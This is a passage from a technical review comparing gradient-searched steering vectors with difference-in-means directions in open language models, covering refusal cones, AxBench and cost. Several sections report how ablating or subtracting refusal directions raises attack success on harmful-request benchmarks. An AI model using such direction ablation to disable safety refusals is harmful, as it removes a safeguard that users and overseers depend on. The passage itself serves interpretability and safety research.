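In a modified example, the output is the first number plus twice the second, and the second number is 0 on every natural text. The average activation is (1, 0) without the behaviour and (4, 0) with it. DIM gives the direction (1, 0), which accounts for the natural difference, and a unit push along it moves the output by 1. The direction with the largest effect is (1, 2) scaled to length 1, or about (0.45, 0.89), and a unit push along it moves the output by 2.24. This direction controls the output more than twice as strongly, but most of its effect comes from the second number,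 which plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

An ablation test does not reveal the problem. The activation (4, 0) has a component of 1.79 along (0.45, 0.89), and removing it gives (3.2, −1.6). The output falls to 3.2 − 2 × 1.6 = 0 because the edit gives the second number a value that it never has on natural text. The first number falls only from 4 to 3.2, but the test makes the behaviour seem to depend on this direction.

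The ablation term in RDO excludes some bad directions. For example, natural activations have no component along (0, 1), so ablating that direction changes nothing and L_abl stays high. But a direction that the model only partly uses can still pass the ablation test. A successful ablation is therefore weaker evidence for a direction optimized by gradient search to pass this test than for one found by a contrastive method.

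### Targets, layer, scale and penalty

Before the search starts, the researcher has to choose the target texts, the layer, the scale α and the weight of the penalty for side effects. RDO takes the first three from DIM.

The target texts matter because cross-entropy compares exact tokens. If a target is written in a style the model would not use, the loss can be high even when the direction produces the right behaviour in different words. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use text generated by each model itself. They generate the targets for addition and ablation by applying the DIM direction, and the texts for L_keep by running the unedited model. They say any other effective intervention could supply the targets. They also note that all their directions share the same targets, which may make it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms. They suggest using more varied targets or a reward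 based on a judge model.

They train at the layer where they extracted the DIM direction and set α to the length of the DIM vector. This makes the comparison fair, but it gives up an advantage of gradient search, which can start from any layer and use L_keep to limit the side effects there. In Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, only one DIM candidate across all the layers and token positions tested could induce refusal without excessive side effects.

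The original RDO algorithm starts from a random direction, but some later work does not. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to have several refusal directions, so that refusal survives when one of them is suppressed. It uses RDO to find each new direction and starts every search from a DIM estimate. RDO is not independent of DIM when used this way, so any agreement between their directions may partly come from that starting point.

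A search can also work without the DIM direction. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) trains rotations of the activations with an objective that does not use it. The rotations still controlled refusal, and they moved activations to places far from the DIM direction. As the paper notes, this does not show that refusal involves more than one direction, since directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are nearly orthogonal by default. A better test would force the rotation towards the DIM direction and measure how much control it loses.

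The weight on L_keep sets the balance between control and side effects. In Qwen2.5 3B, raising it at first reduced the damage to benchmark scores with little loss of control over refusal. Up to a point, then, ablating a single direction could change the model's refusals largely independently of what the benchmarks measure. Beyond that point, the search no longer found an effective direction.

### Training the scale with the direction

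RDO fixes α before training. Many other methods choose it after training by generating hundreds of responses at different strengths for each vector. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train α and the vector v together.

The difficulty is that the model only receives the product αv, so a change to either factor alters the effect of changing the other:

Δ(αv) = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

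If α changes too fast, training becomes unstable, and if it changes too slowly, all the learning happens in v. Bao and colleagues work out how the step sizes should depend on n, the number of entries in an activation. If v has length about 1, its entries are about 1/√n in size, so α has to be about √n to give αv entries of moderate size. With n = 2,500, the entries of v are about 0.02 and α is about 50. Their analysis implies that the step size for α should also grow with √n, while the step size for v should shrink in proportion.

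They tested the method on the steering benchmark AxBench, where scores run from 0 to 2. In this table, "prompt only" means that the researchers added the vector at four prompt tokens and at none of the tokens the model generated:

| Training method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| α fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| α chosen after training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| α trained with v | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
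| α trained with v, prompt only | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |

Vectors trained with α fixed at 1 hardly worked, probably because the entries of v itself would have had to grow much larger. Comparisons between methods can therefore be misleading, since the same training objective can look useless or strong depending on how the researcher handles the scale.

The prompt-only vectors also did much less damage. Gemma 2 9B solved 93.0% of arithmetic problems without steering, 68.4% with prompt-only vectors and 8.6% with vectors added throughout the text. Bao and colleagues report that the best direction for steering only the prompt differs from the best one for steering the whole text. So even for a fixed model, layer and concept, the direction that gradient search finds depends on which tokens the researcher edits.

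The training objective also affects the scores. Bao and colleagues got higher scores, up to 1.102 on Qwen2.5 32B, when they trained the prompt-only vectors to make a response with the concept more probable than one without it, rather than only to raise the probability of the response with the concept.

### Penalising the change in the output

Researchers often limit side effects by penalising the length of the steering vector, but two vectors of the same length can have very different effects on the output. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise the change in the output probabilities instead.

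They add a vector u to the activation after the last layer, just before the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. If W is the matrix that makes this conversion, u changes the scores by Wu. For small u, the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities is approximately half the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by its original probability:

KL ≈ ½ Var(Wu)

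Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, each with probability 0.5. Raising both scores by 0.2 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score change has zero variance, so the estimated KL divergence is zero. Raising one score by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.04 and an estimated KL divergence of 0.02, close to the exact value of 0.0196. A penalty on the length of the score change would be the same in both cases.

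Entesari and colleagues optimised a separate vector for every token position of every response, using a reward model that scores how good a response is. On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they compared penalties:

| Penalty | Best reward | Length of the vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Change in output probabilities | 9.60 | 340 | 48 |

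Compared with no penalty, the new penalty cut the KL divergence by about 70% but shortened the vectors by only 28%. The difference in reward is less convincing, because rewards varied by about 3 points between prompts and the same reward model was used for training and evaluation. The length penalty kept the output closest to the original, but its reward was below the 8.89 from sampling 256 unsteered responses and keeping the best. A weaker length penalty might have done better.

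L_keep in RDO also penalises changes in output probabilities, but only on inputs where the behaviour is normally absent. The two methods serve different purposes. Vectors that are fitted to one prompt and added after the model has done nearly all its processing can control the output, but they can't show much about how the model produces a behaviour.

### Vectors that imitate reinforcement learning

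Gradient search can also help researchers study how further training changed a model. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, studied reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. This training can change every weight in the model. They asked how much of the improvement they could reproduce with the original weights frozen, by training one vector for each chosen layer and adding it at every token of every input.

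Training the fixed vectors to make the original model imitate the version trained with reinforcement learning recovered more than 85% of that training's improvement on most tasks. The method worked much less well when the target model had not come from reinforcement learning, and the results got worse as the target's outputs differed more from the original's.

Vectors near the output also did poorly, as they had in GPT-2. The gradients there were about as large as in early layers, so a weak training signal was not the cause. When Cai and colleagues let the strength of the vector vary with the token, results improved at all four late layers they tested. Adding the same number of parameters without this variation did not reproduce the improvement. A fixed vector added in an earlier layer can have different effects on different tokens because the rest of the network processes it, but an edit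 made late in the network has to vary with the token.

More than one solution worked. On science questions, the first set of vectors brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 67.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained further sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the eighth set still reached 62.0% by itself. A direction found by gradient search may therefore be only one of many that work.

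These vectors are also a real case in which to check for the opposite risk. Cai and colleagues found that the trained vectors had only 1–2% of their squared length in the 10% of principal components along which the original model's activations vary most. A random direction would have about 10% there. Gradient search had mostly found directions in which activations normally vary little. When the researchers confined the vectors to the 30% of components with the most variance, accuracy hardly improved.

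The vectors may still capture a real difference between the models despite having little of their energy in the high-variance components, because a difference that matters for reasoning may be small compared with differences in topic or wording. Cai and colleagues also measured how activations shifted during reinforcement learning. While training was stable, those shifts had little of their energy in the high-variance components either, so the vectors resemble the real effect of training in this respect. Vectors trained to imitate differently tuned versions of the same model also tended to point in similar directions, which would be unlikely if the search were picking arbitrary ones. Most gradient searches for a behaviour have no second model to check against, so their results cannot be supported in this way.

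## Head-to-head comparisons of the two methods

Gradient search optimises the effect on the output directly, so it ought to control behaviour better than a difference in means. Experiments that run both methods on the same model mostly confirm this, but the advantage ranges from nothing to more than double and depends heavily on details such as how the researchers set the steering strength.

### RDO against DIM on refusal

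Wollschläger and colleagues compared the two methods on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They computed both directions from the same data and at the same layer, and shifted the activations by the same amount along each. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, averaged over the seven models, on three sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT here means the set of requests published with the judge of the same name.

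| Requests | Unedited | DIM ablated | RDO ablated | DIM subtracted | RDO subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 4.1 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.3 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 14.1 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 64.4 |

Ablating either direction had almost the same effect. This may be because RDO's target texts were generated using DIM, so the search optimizes its direction to reproduce DIM's effect and does little to push it further.

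Subtracting the RDO direction had a larger average effect than subtracting the DIM direction, by 4 points on JailbreakBench but only 1.2 and 0.2 points on the other two sets. Most of the difference comes from two models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B, where RDO led by between 5 and 11 points on every set. In Gemma 2 2B, DIM led on all three. Wollschläger and colleagues report one trained direction per model and no error bars, so a difference of a point or two could be noise. On 128 harmless requests, adding the RDO direction induced refusal slightly more often than adding the DIM direction in most of the models.

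RDO has a clearer advantage in precision. In earlier work, ablating the DIM direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without ablation, 52.8 with the DIM direction ablated and 56.7 with the RDO direction ablated. The loss was smaller with RDO in all seven models, by 0.3 to 4.6 points, and by about 40% on average. On three other benchmarks, which test general knowledge, science and arithmetic, neither method changed any model's score by as much as 3 points.

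The obvious reason for the gain is the penalty term L_keep, which penalises changes to the model's answers on harmless requests. Those requests were ordinary instructions, so the benefit carried over to a kind of question that the training had not targeted. In Qwen2.5 3B, several penalty settings produced directions that affected refusal more than DIM did and lowered benchmark scores less.

Precision also matters when the aim is to make a model refuse more. XSTest is a set of harmless requests for detecting models that refuse too readily. Wollschläger and colleagues added each direction to Gemma 2 2B at a range of strengths and recorded how often the model refused XSTest requests and harmful requests. At any given rate of false refusals, the RDO direction made the model refuse at least as many harmful requests as the DIM direction did, and often more. They ran this test on only one small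 model, so it is weaker evidence than the TruthfulQA result.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found a similar pattern in an independent comparison. Winninger reimplemented Wollschläger and colleagues' search for cones of directions and compared it with DIM, ablating one direction for each method. The ASRs were close for Qwen2.5 7B (65% for DIM and 67% for gradient search), Qwen3 1.7B (80% and 76%) and Qwen3 4B (51% and 52%). In Qwen3 8B, ablating the DIM direction hardly affected refusal, with an ASR of 7%, while gradient search reached 23%. Gradient search therefore seems to add little to ablation when DIM already works well, and to help more when DIM fails. Neither direction accounted for most of the refusals in Qwen3 8B, and Winninger attributes this to refusal in that model depending on several directions.

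### Five hundred concepts on AxBench

Refusal is a single behaviour, and it is unusually easy to control. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods on a much wider range of concepts. It sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each concept was a short description of something a text might contain, and each had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

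For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 different strengths. Half of the instructions were used to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other half were used to score the method. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so an answer that keeps mentioning the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

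Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | – | 0.615–0.741 |
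| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DIM | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Plain trained vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction that researchers can steer with. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to make text containing it more probable. It uses the detection scores to set how strongly to steer.

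ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as DIM. But the simplest kind of gradient search, which only trains a vector to raise the probability of the example texts, came last because it used a fixed scale. In the results that Bao and colleagues list, the same objective scored well above DIM when the scale was handled better.

The choice of layer can also bias a comparison. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found that the best layer for a contrastive vector varies widely between concepts, and they argue that testing every concept at the same layer makes such vectors look less reliable than they are. AxBench tested at fixed layers, so its scores for DIM are probably somewhat low. Trained vectors might also improve with a free choice of layer.

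### What a higher score shows

When two directions act on the same model at the same layer, the one that scores higher has the stronger causal effect on the output, at least for those inputs and that judge. The best score so far is also a lower limit on how much control a single direction can give. ReFT-r1 showed that one direction can do more with most concepts than DIM's low score on AxBench might have suggested.

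A higher steering score does not mean that a direction is closer to what the model uses. Prompting has the best average steering score on AxBench without identifying any direction, so a method can steer well without learning anything about the model's internals. Gradient search can also score well by exploiting directions along which natural activations hardly vary. Detecting a concept well does not guarantee steering well. DIM and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but DIM's steering score is more than twice the probe's. The plain trained vector detects nearly as well as either but barely steers.

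A method with a low score may also have found something real, as the dispute over SAEs illustrates. An SAE learns its features without labels, and AxBench relied on labels that a language model had written for them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled the features of Gemma 2 9B by checking which ones were active on posts that Stack Exchange users had tagged with a given topic. They then held the chosen feature at a fixed value while the model answered AxBench's instructions. Prompting still did better, but for several of the forums the scores came close to those of LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

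Part of this improvement came from easier concepts. The new labels were simple tags such as "baseball", and prompting scores rose too. But SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which suggests that many of the old labels had misdescribed what the features do. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge model gave 0 for the concept to some answers that matched or nearly matched the label. Bao and colleagues cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), where more careful selection of features gave SAEs a score of 0.546 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.191 at the same layer in AxBench.

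### Trained vectors against prompting

By 2026, trained vectors had caught up with prompting on some models. The table shows the best of Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors, which they trained on pairs of responses with and without the concept. The Gemma scores for prompting, LoReFT and DIM come from Wu and colleagues. LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method on AxBench, trains an edit to the activations in several dimensions instead of one.

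| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Trained vector on prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| DIM | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |

The trained vector beat prompting on two of the three models and scored nearly three times as high as DIM on both Gemma models. Its lead over prompting was small on Qwen2.5 32B, where Bao and colleagues tested only 100 concepts. Prompting interfered less with other tasks. Qwen2.5 32B solved 97.0% of a set of arithmetic problems without steering, 93.4% with a steering prompt and 79.2% with the trained vector. However, the steering prompt was the easiest method to override when the user's instructions told the model to avoid the concept.

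The gap between trained and contrastive vectors is narrower on some tasks. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies AxBench's scoring to a different task, steering answers towards one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks from simple ones such as remembering to complex ones such as creating. For the level "understand", gradient optimisation of sparse features scored 0.950, optimisation without the sparse features scored 0.907, and contrastive activation addition scored 0.752. None of the methods did well on "remember", because the models elaborate by default and this level required them to stop. A contrastive vector can evidently score within about 20% of a trained one on some tasks and less than half as much on others.

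### Steering towards correct reasoning

When neither method works, comparing them can help locate the problem. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would make a model reason correctly. They trained a small model, with 3 million parameters, from scratch on an arithmetic game they call ChainSearch. The model must combine some or all of six given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it could answer 10 × 50 − 75. It writes out its search step by step, including abandoned attempts and backtracking, and it solved 71% of the test problems.

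From early in the search, linear probes on the model's activations predicted better than chance whether it would succeed, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with the probes' weights, with DIM vectors, and with vectors trained by gradient descent to make a correct final answer more probable. They varied the layer, model component, token position and steering strength.

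None of this steering reliably helped. Steering the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, corrected at most five answers on 256 problems. The DIM vectors that corrected five also made four correct answers wrong, and the trained vectors that corrected five made three wrong. Probe vectors applied to all 22 available heads corrected three and made seven wrong. Steering at more points in the search changed more answers but mostly made them worse.

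The trained vectors served as a control to check whether DIM failed because of the way it picks its direction. They failed too, so the more likely explanation is that adding a fixed vector in one place cannot improve this kind of search, however well the vector is chosen.

The control has weaknesses, though. During training, the loss measured how probable the right answer was after a search the model had already written. In the test, the model wrote a new search with the vector in place. A vector could therefore lower the training loss by helping the model write down the answer, without improving the search. A sample of 256 problems is also too small to rule out a real gain of a percentage point or two. Cai and colleagues did improve reasoning with fixed vectors, by training them at several layers to imitate a model that already reasoned better. Nwadike and colleagues' result is therefore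 stronger evidence against a single correctness direction in this small model than against trained vectors for reasoning in general.

### Data, tuning and computing cost

Gradient search does not seem to need many more examples than DIM. Wollschläger and colleagues gave both methods the same 1,184 harmful requests and as many harmless ones, and RDO converged in less than one pass through them. On AxBench, 72 examples with the concept and 72 without were enough for ReFT-r1 to beat DIM. Gradient search also needs target texts, because labelling a request "harmful" does not specify what the model should write under the intervention.

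DIM has few settings, but finding the right layer and strength can take a lot of work. AxBench's procedure requires 140 steered answers for every concept, each scored by a judge model, even though it doesn't search over layers. Robertson and colleagues allowed 50 trials per concept, each testing one combination of layer and strength. To shorten the search, they measured how consistent the differences between paired examples were at the last token of the prompt, before any steering, and then searched only the 15 most consistent layers. They then needed 39.8% fewer trials on average to get within 5% of the best score. However, more searching does not help with every concept. The best score they could find tended to be lower when the direction varied more from one question to another (correlation −0.46).

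Robertson and colleagues say that trained vectors can give strong control but are harder to train and interpret, and have more settings to tune. Bao and colleagues also found their training very sensitive to its settings. But they only had to tune these once per layer, using three concepts, and could then train vectors for hundreds of other concepts without choosing a strength for each. DIM is probably less work for a single behaviour, but gradient search may need less tuning when there are many concepts.

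Computing cost favours contrastive methods by a wide margin. DIM has to run the model once on each example, whereas gradient search has to run it forwards and backwards hundreds of times on batches of examples. Nwadike and colleagues could afford to train vectors at dozens of places because their model was so small. Winninger estimates the cost of cone optimisation on a model with 8 billion parameters by multiplying four quantities:

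1,000 steps × 64 examples per step × 1,000 tokens per example × 8 billion parameters ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷

Winninger's rounded estimate is 10¹⁸ operations, which take hours on a laptop with a high-end graphics card. The estimate is for a cone with several dimensions and assumes long texts, so a search for one direction with short targets should take less computation.

Winninger's alternative takes seconds. It trains a small kernel classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by comparing their activations with labelled examples. It then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. This requires computing gradients only through the classifier, not through the language model. Winninger puts the main step at about 5 × 10⁹ operations. That figure excludes running the language model to collect the activations, which would take roughly 10¹⁵ operations for 1,000 requests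 of 100 tokens each. Even with this included, cone optimisation takes several hundred times as many operations.

Gradient search used more computation but did not consistently find a stronger direction in Winninger's tests. With one direction ablated on Qwen2.5 7B, the kernel method had an attack success rate of 77%, compared with 67% for gradient search. The two methods were within 3 percentage points of each other on the three Qwen3 models where Winninger ran both. The comparison may favour the kernel method because its training examples came partly from HarmBench, which also supplied the test requests, while gradient search trained on a different set. Winninger also ran gradient search on compressed versions of the models so that they would fit on the laptop, which could have made its directions less accurate.

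## Experiments on how many directions control a behaviour

More than one direction may control a behaviour, and researchers count these directions in two ways. The dimension of a concept cone is the number of orthogonal directions that can each control the behaviour alone. Steering dimensionality is the number of directions that an experimenter has to edit together to control it reliably. The two numbers can differ. For example, a behaviour could have a five-dimensional cone and a steering dimensionality of one, because editing any one of the five directions would be enough to control it.

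### What a concept cone is

Wollschläger and colleagues define a concept cone by N orthonormal vectors b₁, …, b_N, which means that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. The cone consists of every combination of them with non-negative coefficients, except the zero vector:

C = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, not all of them 0}

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two vectors. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.8, −0.6). Every direction in the cone must satisfy monotonic scaling and surgical ablation, the two requirements for a single refusal direction. Claiming that a cone controls refusal is therefore stronger than claiming that N individual directions do, because all the directions between them must also meet these requirements.

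The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction reduces refusal, so the effects of a combination with mixed signs could cancel. The directions must be at right angles to each other so that the search doesn't return N slightly different copies of one direction.

### Searching for a cone

The search extends Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO) and uses the same three-part loss. It starts from N random orthonormal vectors and repeats these steps:

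1. Draw random directions from the cone and average the loss over them.
2. Average the loss over the N basis vectors and add this to the first average.
3. Move every basis vector a small step against the gradient of the total.
4. Make the vectors orthonormal again.

Each sampled direction has the form r = s₁b₁ + … + s_N b_N, so the gradient of its loss with respect to each basis vector bᵢ scales with the coefficient sᵢ. A sample from the middle of the cone therefore adjusts all the basis vectors about equally, while a sample near b₁ mostly adjusts b₁.

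The basis vectors get their own loss because they are the corners of the cone, where directions tend to stop working first, and random samples rarely land near a corner. Wollschläger and colleagues found that the extra term made training more stable and improved the worst directions in the cone. They also sample uniformly from the part of the unit sphere inside the cone. Drawing weights that add up to 1 and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1 would instead oversample directions near the corners.

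The last step uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes the vectors in order and removes from each its components along the earlier ones. For example, if a gradient step leaves b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0.3, 0.9), the procedure keeps b₁, subtracts 0.3b₁ from b₂ to get (0, 0.9), and rescales this to (0, 1).

From the final training steps, the researchers pick a basis in which every vector controls refusal. If there isn't one, they pick the basis whose sampled directions work best. A cone they report as five-dimensional may therefore have basis vectors that don't control refusal, so the spread of results within a cone is more informative than its reported dimension.

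### Cones for refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues trained cones of increasing dimension on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time, and measured the attack success rate for each. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

Some directions in these cones work better than others. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the lowest attack success rates among the sampled directions fell considerably as the cone's dimension increased, and they fell faster in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. But a 1,536-dimensional space has room for far more than five orthogonal directions, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

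Inducing refusal by adding the directions was easier than suppressing it by ablating them. Even in the high-dimensional Qwen2.5 cones, most directions induced refusal when added.

In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions got much worse at five dimensions. The researchers also sampled several directions from each of this model's cones and, for every request, counted only the one with the largest effect. The resulting ASR rose with cone dimension up to four and then levelled off. They infer that the model probably has no five-dimensional refusal cone. But the search may have missed one, as Adam missed vectors that another optimiser found in the 2019 experiments on reproducing sentences.

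They used the same kind of test to check whether different directions have different effects. For comparison, they ablated the single RDO direction, randomly sampled the same number of responses, and again kept the best one for each request. With few samples, using different directions from the four-dimensional cone gave a higher ASR than sampling repeatedly with the single direction. With many samples, randomness mattered more than the choice of direction. They conclude that the directions capture complementary aspects of refusal.

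### Could one direction explain the whole cone?

A cone could also appear in a model where refusal depends on a single direction, u, because other directions would work to the extent that they overlap with u. The calculation below is original to this report, not taken from Wollschläger and colleagues.

Place N orthonormal vectors evenly around u, so that

u = (b₁ + … + b_N)/√N

Each basis vector then has a cosine similarity of 1/√N with u, which is 0.71 for two vectors and 0.45 for five. Adding a vector of length α along one of them changes the component along u by α/√N. Ablating one of them from an activation that lies along u removes 1/N of that component. With two vectors, for example, the activation (5, 5) has a component of 7.07 along u = (0.71, 0.71). Ablating b₁ gives (0, 5), which has a component of 3.54 along u, half the original.

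More generally, a direction whose cosine with u is c passes on a fraction c of a push, but ablating it removes a fraction c². The basis vectors have the lowest cosines in the cone. Most directions lie closer to the middle and do much better, as the averages over uniformly sampled directions show:

| Dimensions | Share of a push that reaches u: worst | Average | Share of u's component that ablation removes: worst | Average |
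|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 50% | 85% | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 84% | 20% | 71% |

If only u matters, larger cones should have much weaker worst directions but only slightly weaker typical ones, and addition should lose less of its effect than ablation. The refusal cones show both patterns.

The one-direction account also limits the size of a cone. The squared cosines between u and any set of orthonormal vectors add up to at most 1, so if a direction needs a cosine of at least c with u to control refusal, at most 1/c² orthogonal directions can control it. A minimum cosine between 0.45 and 0.50 would give a limit of four, as in Gemma 2 2B.

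Other results fit this explanation less well. Ablating a corner of a four-dimensional cone leaves 75% of the component along u, so refusal would have to stop after losing a quarter of its signal. This is possible if refusal has a sharp threshold. The losses may also compound, because the experiments ablate the direction at every layer. If each of three successive stages writes along u in proportion to what it reads there, ablation leaves 75% of the signal after the first, 56% after the second and 42% after the third.

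The effect of model size is harder to explain, because the limit of 1/c² does not depend on the dimension of the activations. Larger Qwen2.5 models would have larger cones only if their refusals failed after a smaller loss along u, and the account gives no reason to expect that.

Using different directions for different requests worked better than using one, which is also evidence against the one-direction account. If only u mattered, the best single direction should do at least as well as any other on every request. However, ablating directions away from the middle of the cone also disturbs the text in different ways, so the responses probably varied more than responses sampled with one fixed direction. Picking the best response from a more varied set gives a higher score even if refusal has only one mechanism.

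The cones therefore show that many directions control refusal, but these directions could all act through the same mechanism. One could test this by plotting each sampled direction's effect against its angle to the middle of the cone. If u alone accounts for the effects, directions at the same angle should affect refusal about equally.

### Cones for true and false statements

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the method to simple factual statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. The model had to answer "Yes" if a statement was true and "No" if it was false. They trained cones whose directions would produce "Yes" for false statements when added and "No" for true ones when ablated. They then ablated 64 sampled directions per cone and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. The table gives the average percentage for each number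 of dimensions:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

As with refusal, larger models had larger working cones. No cone did better than a single direction, so the results measure how many directions work rather than how many are needed.

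The near-perfect scores are a weak test of the cone's corners, because Yu and colleagues drew each coefficient uniformly between 0 and 1, which favours the middle. If a single direction through the middle of a five-dimensional cone controlled the behaviour, ablating a direction sampled this way would remove nearly 80% of the component along it on average. In an experiment with two possible answers, the intervention also only has to make one answer more likely than the other.

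The figures for Qwen2.5 3B probably reflect failures of the search. Its four-dimensional cone did much better than its two-dimensional one. But every four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional cones, such as the one between (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₃ + b₄)/√2, so the search very likely missed a better two-dimensional cone.

Yu and colleagues also compared the basis vectors with the difference-in-means (DIM) direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the first basis vector had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with DIM, depending on the size of the cone, and the others had cosines of around 10⁻⁹. They conclude that DIM captures only one facet of how the model represents truth. But two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and 10⁻⁹ is zero apart from rounding. Something in the procedure must have made the other vectors orthogonal to DIM, so their lack of overlap is not evidence about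 the model. The first vector's low cosine is more informative. If all the cone's directions work through a single u, that u is probably not the DIM direction, because almost none of the DIM direction lies in the space the cone spans.

The method did not work for every concept. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for the sentiment of film reviews. They could not start the search properly for toxicity, because they had no single working direction for generating the target texts. A cone could still exist for either concept.

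### Ablating several directions together

To find out how many directions are needed, an experimenter can ablate one, then several at once, and see whether the effect keeps growing. Winninger did this on Qwen2.5 7B and four Qwen3 reasoning models, using both the kernel method, which takes directions from a small classifier, and a reimplementation of the cone search. The table gives ASRs in percent by the number of directions ablated:

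| Model | Unedited | Kernel: 1 | 3 | 5 | Cone search: 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 77 | 75 | 96 | 67 | 72 | 72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 73 | 72 | 94 | 76 | 78 | 79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 52 | 83 | 92 | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 20 | 62 | 73 | 23 | 28 | 34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 17 | 19 | – | – | – |

A single direction, whether from DIM or another method, had a large effect in the smaller models but not in Qwen3 8B or 14B, so Winninger attributes refusal in the larger models to several directions. A further method groups harmful requests by topic and computes a DIM vector for each group. Its effect in Qwen3 8B also grew with the number of directions, from 2% with one to 37% with five.

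Larger Qwen2.5 models had more directions that worked alone, but no single direction tested in the larger Qwen3 models worked well. Size may not explain this difference, because the models come from two generations and only the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning.

As a control, Winninger ablated random directions. Ablating up to ten did not change the refusal rate of Qwen3 8B or 14B. In Qwen3 1.7B, random ablations raised the ASR from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect in that model probably comes from general disruption. For the larger models, the control is weaker than it appears because their activations have thousands of dimensions. Ten random directions contain well under 1% of an activation's squared length, so ablating them barely changes the activation. A better control would ablate directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the refusal directions.

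The later directions from the kernel method were also poor at inducing refusal. Adding the first direction made Qwen3 8B refuse harmless requests. Adding the second made it refuse some, but soon made the output meaningless. The third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth had no effect. Ablating the later directions without the first was also much less effective. Winninger does not know whether the difference between adding and ablating comes from an implementation error or from the structure of refusal.

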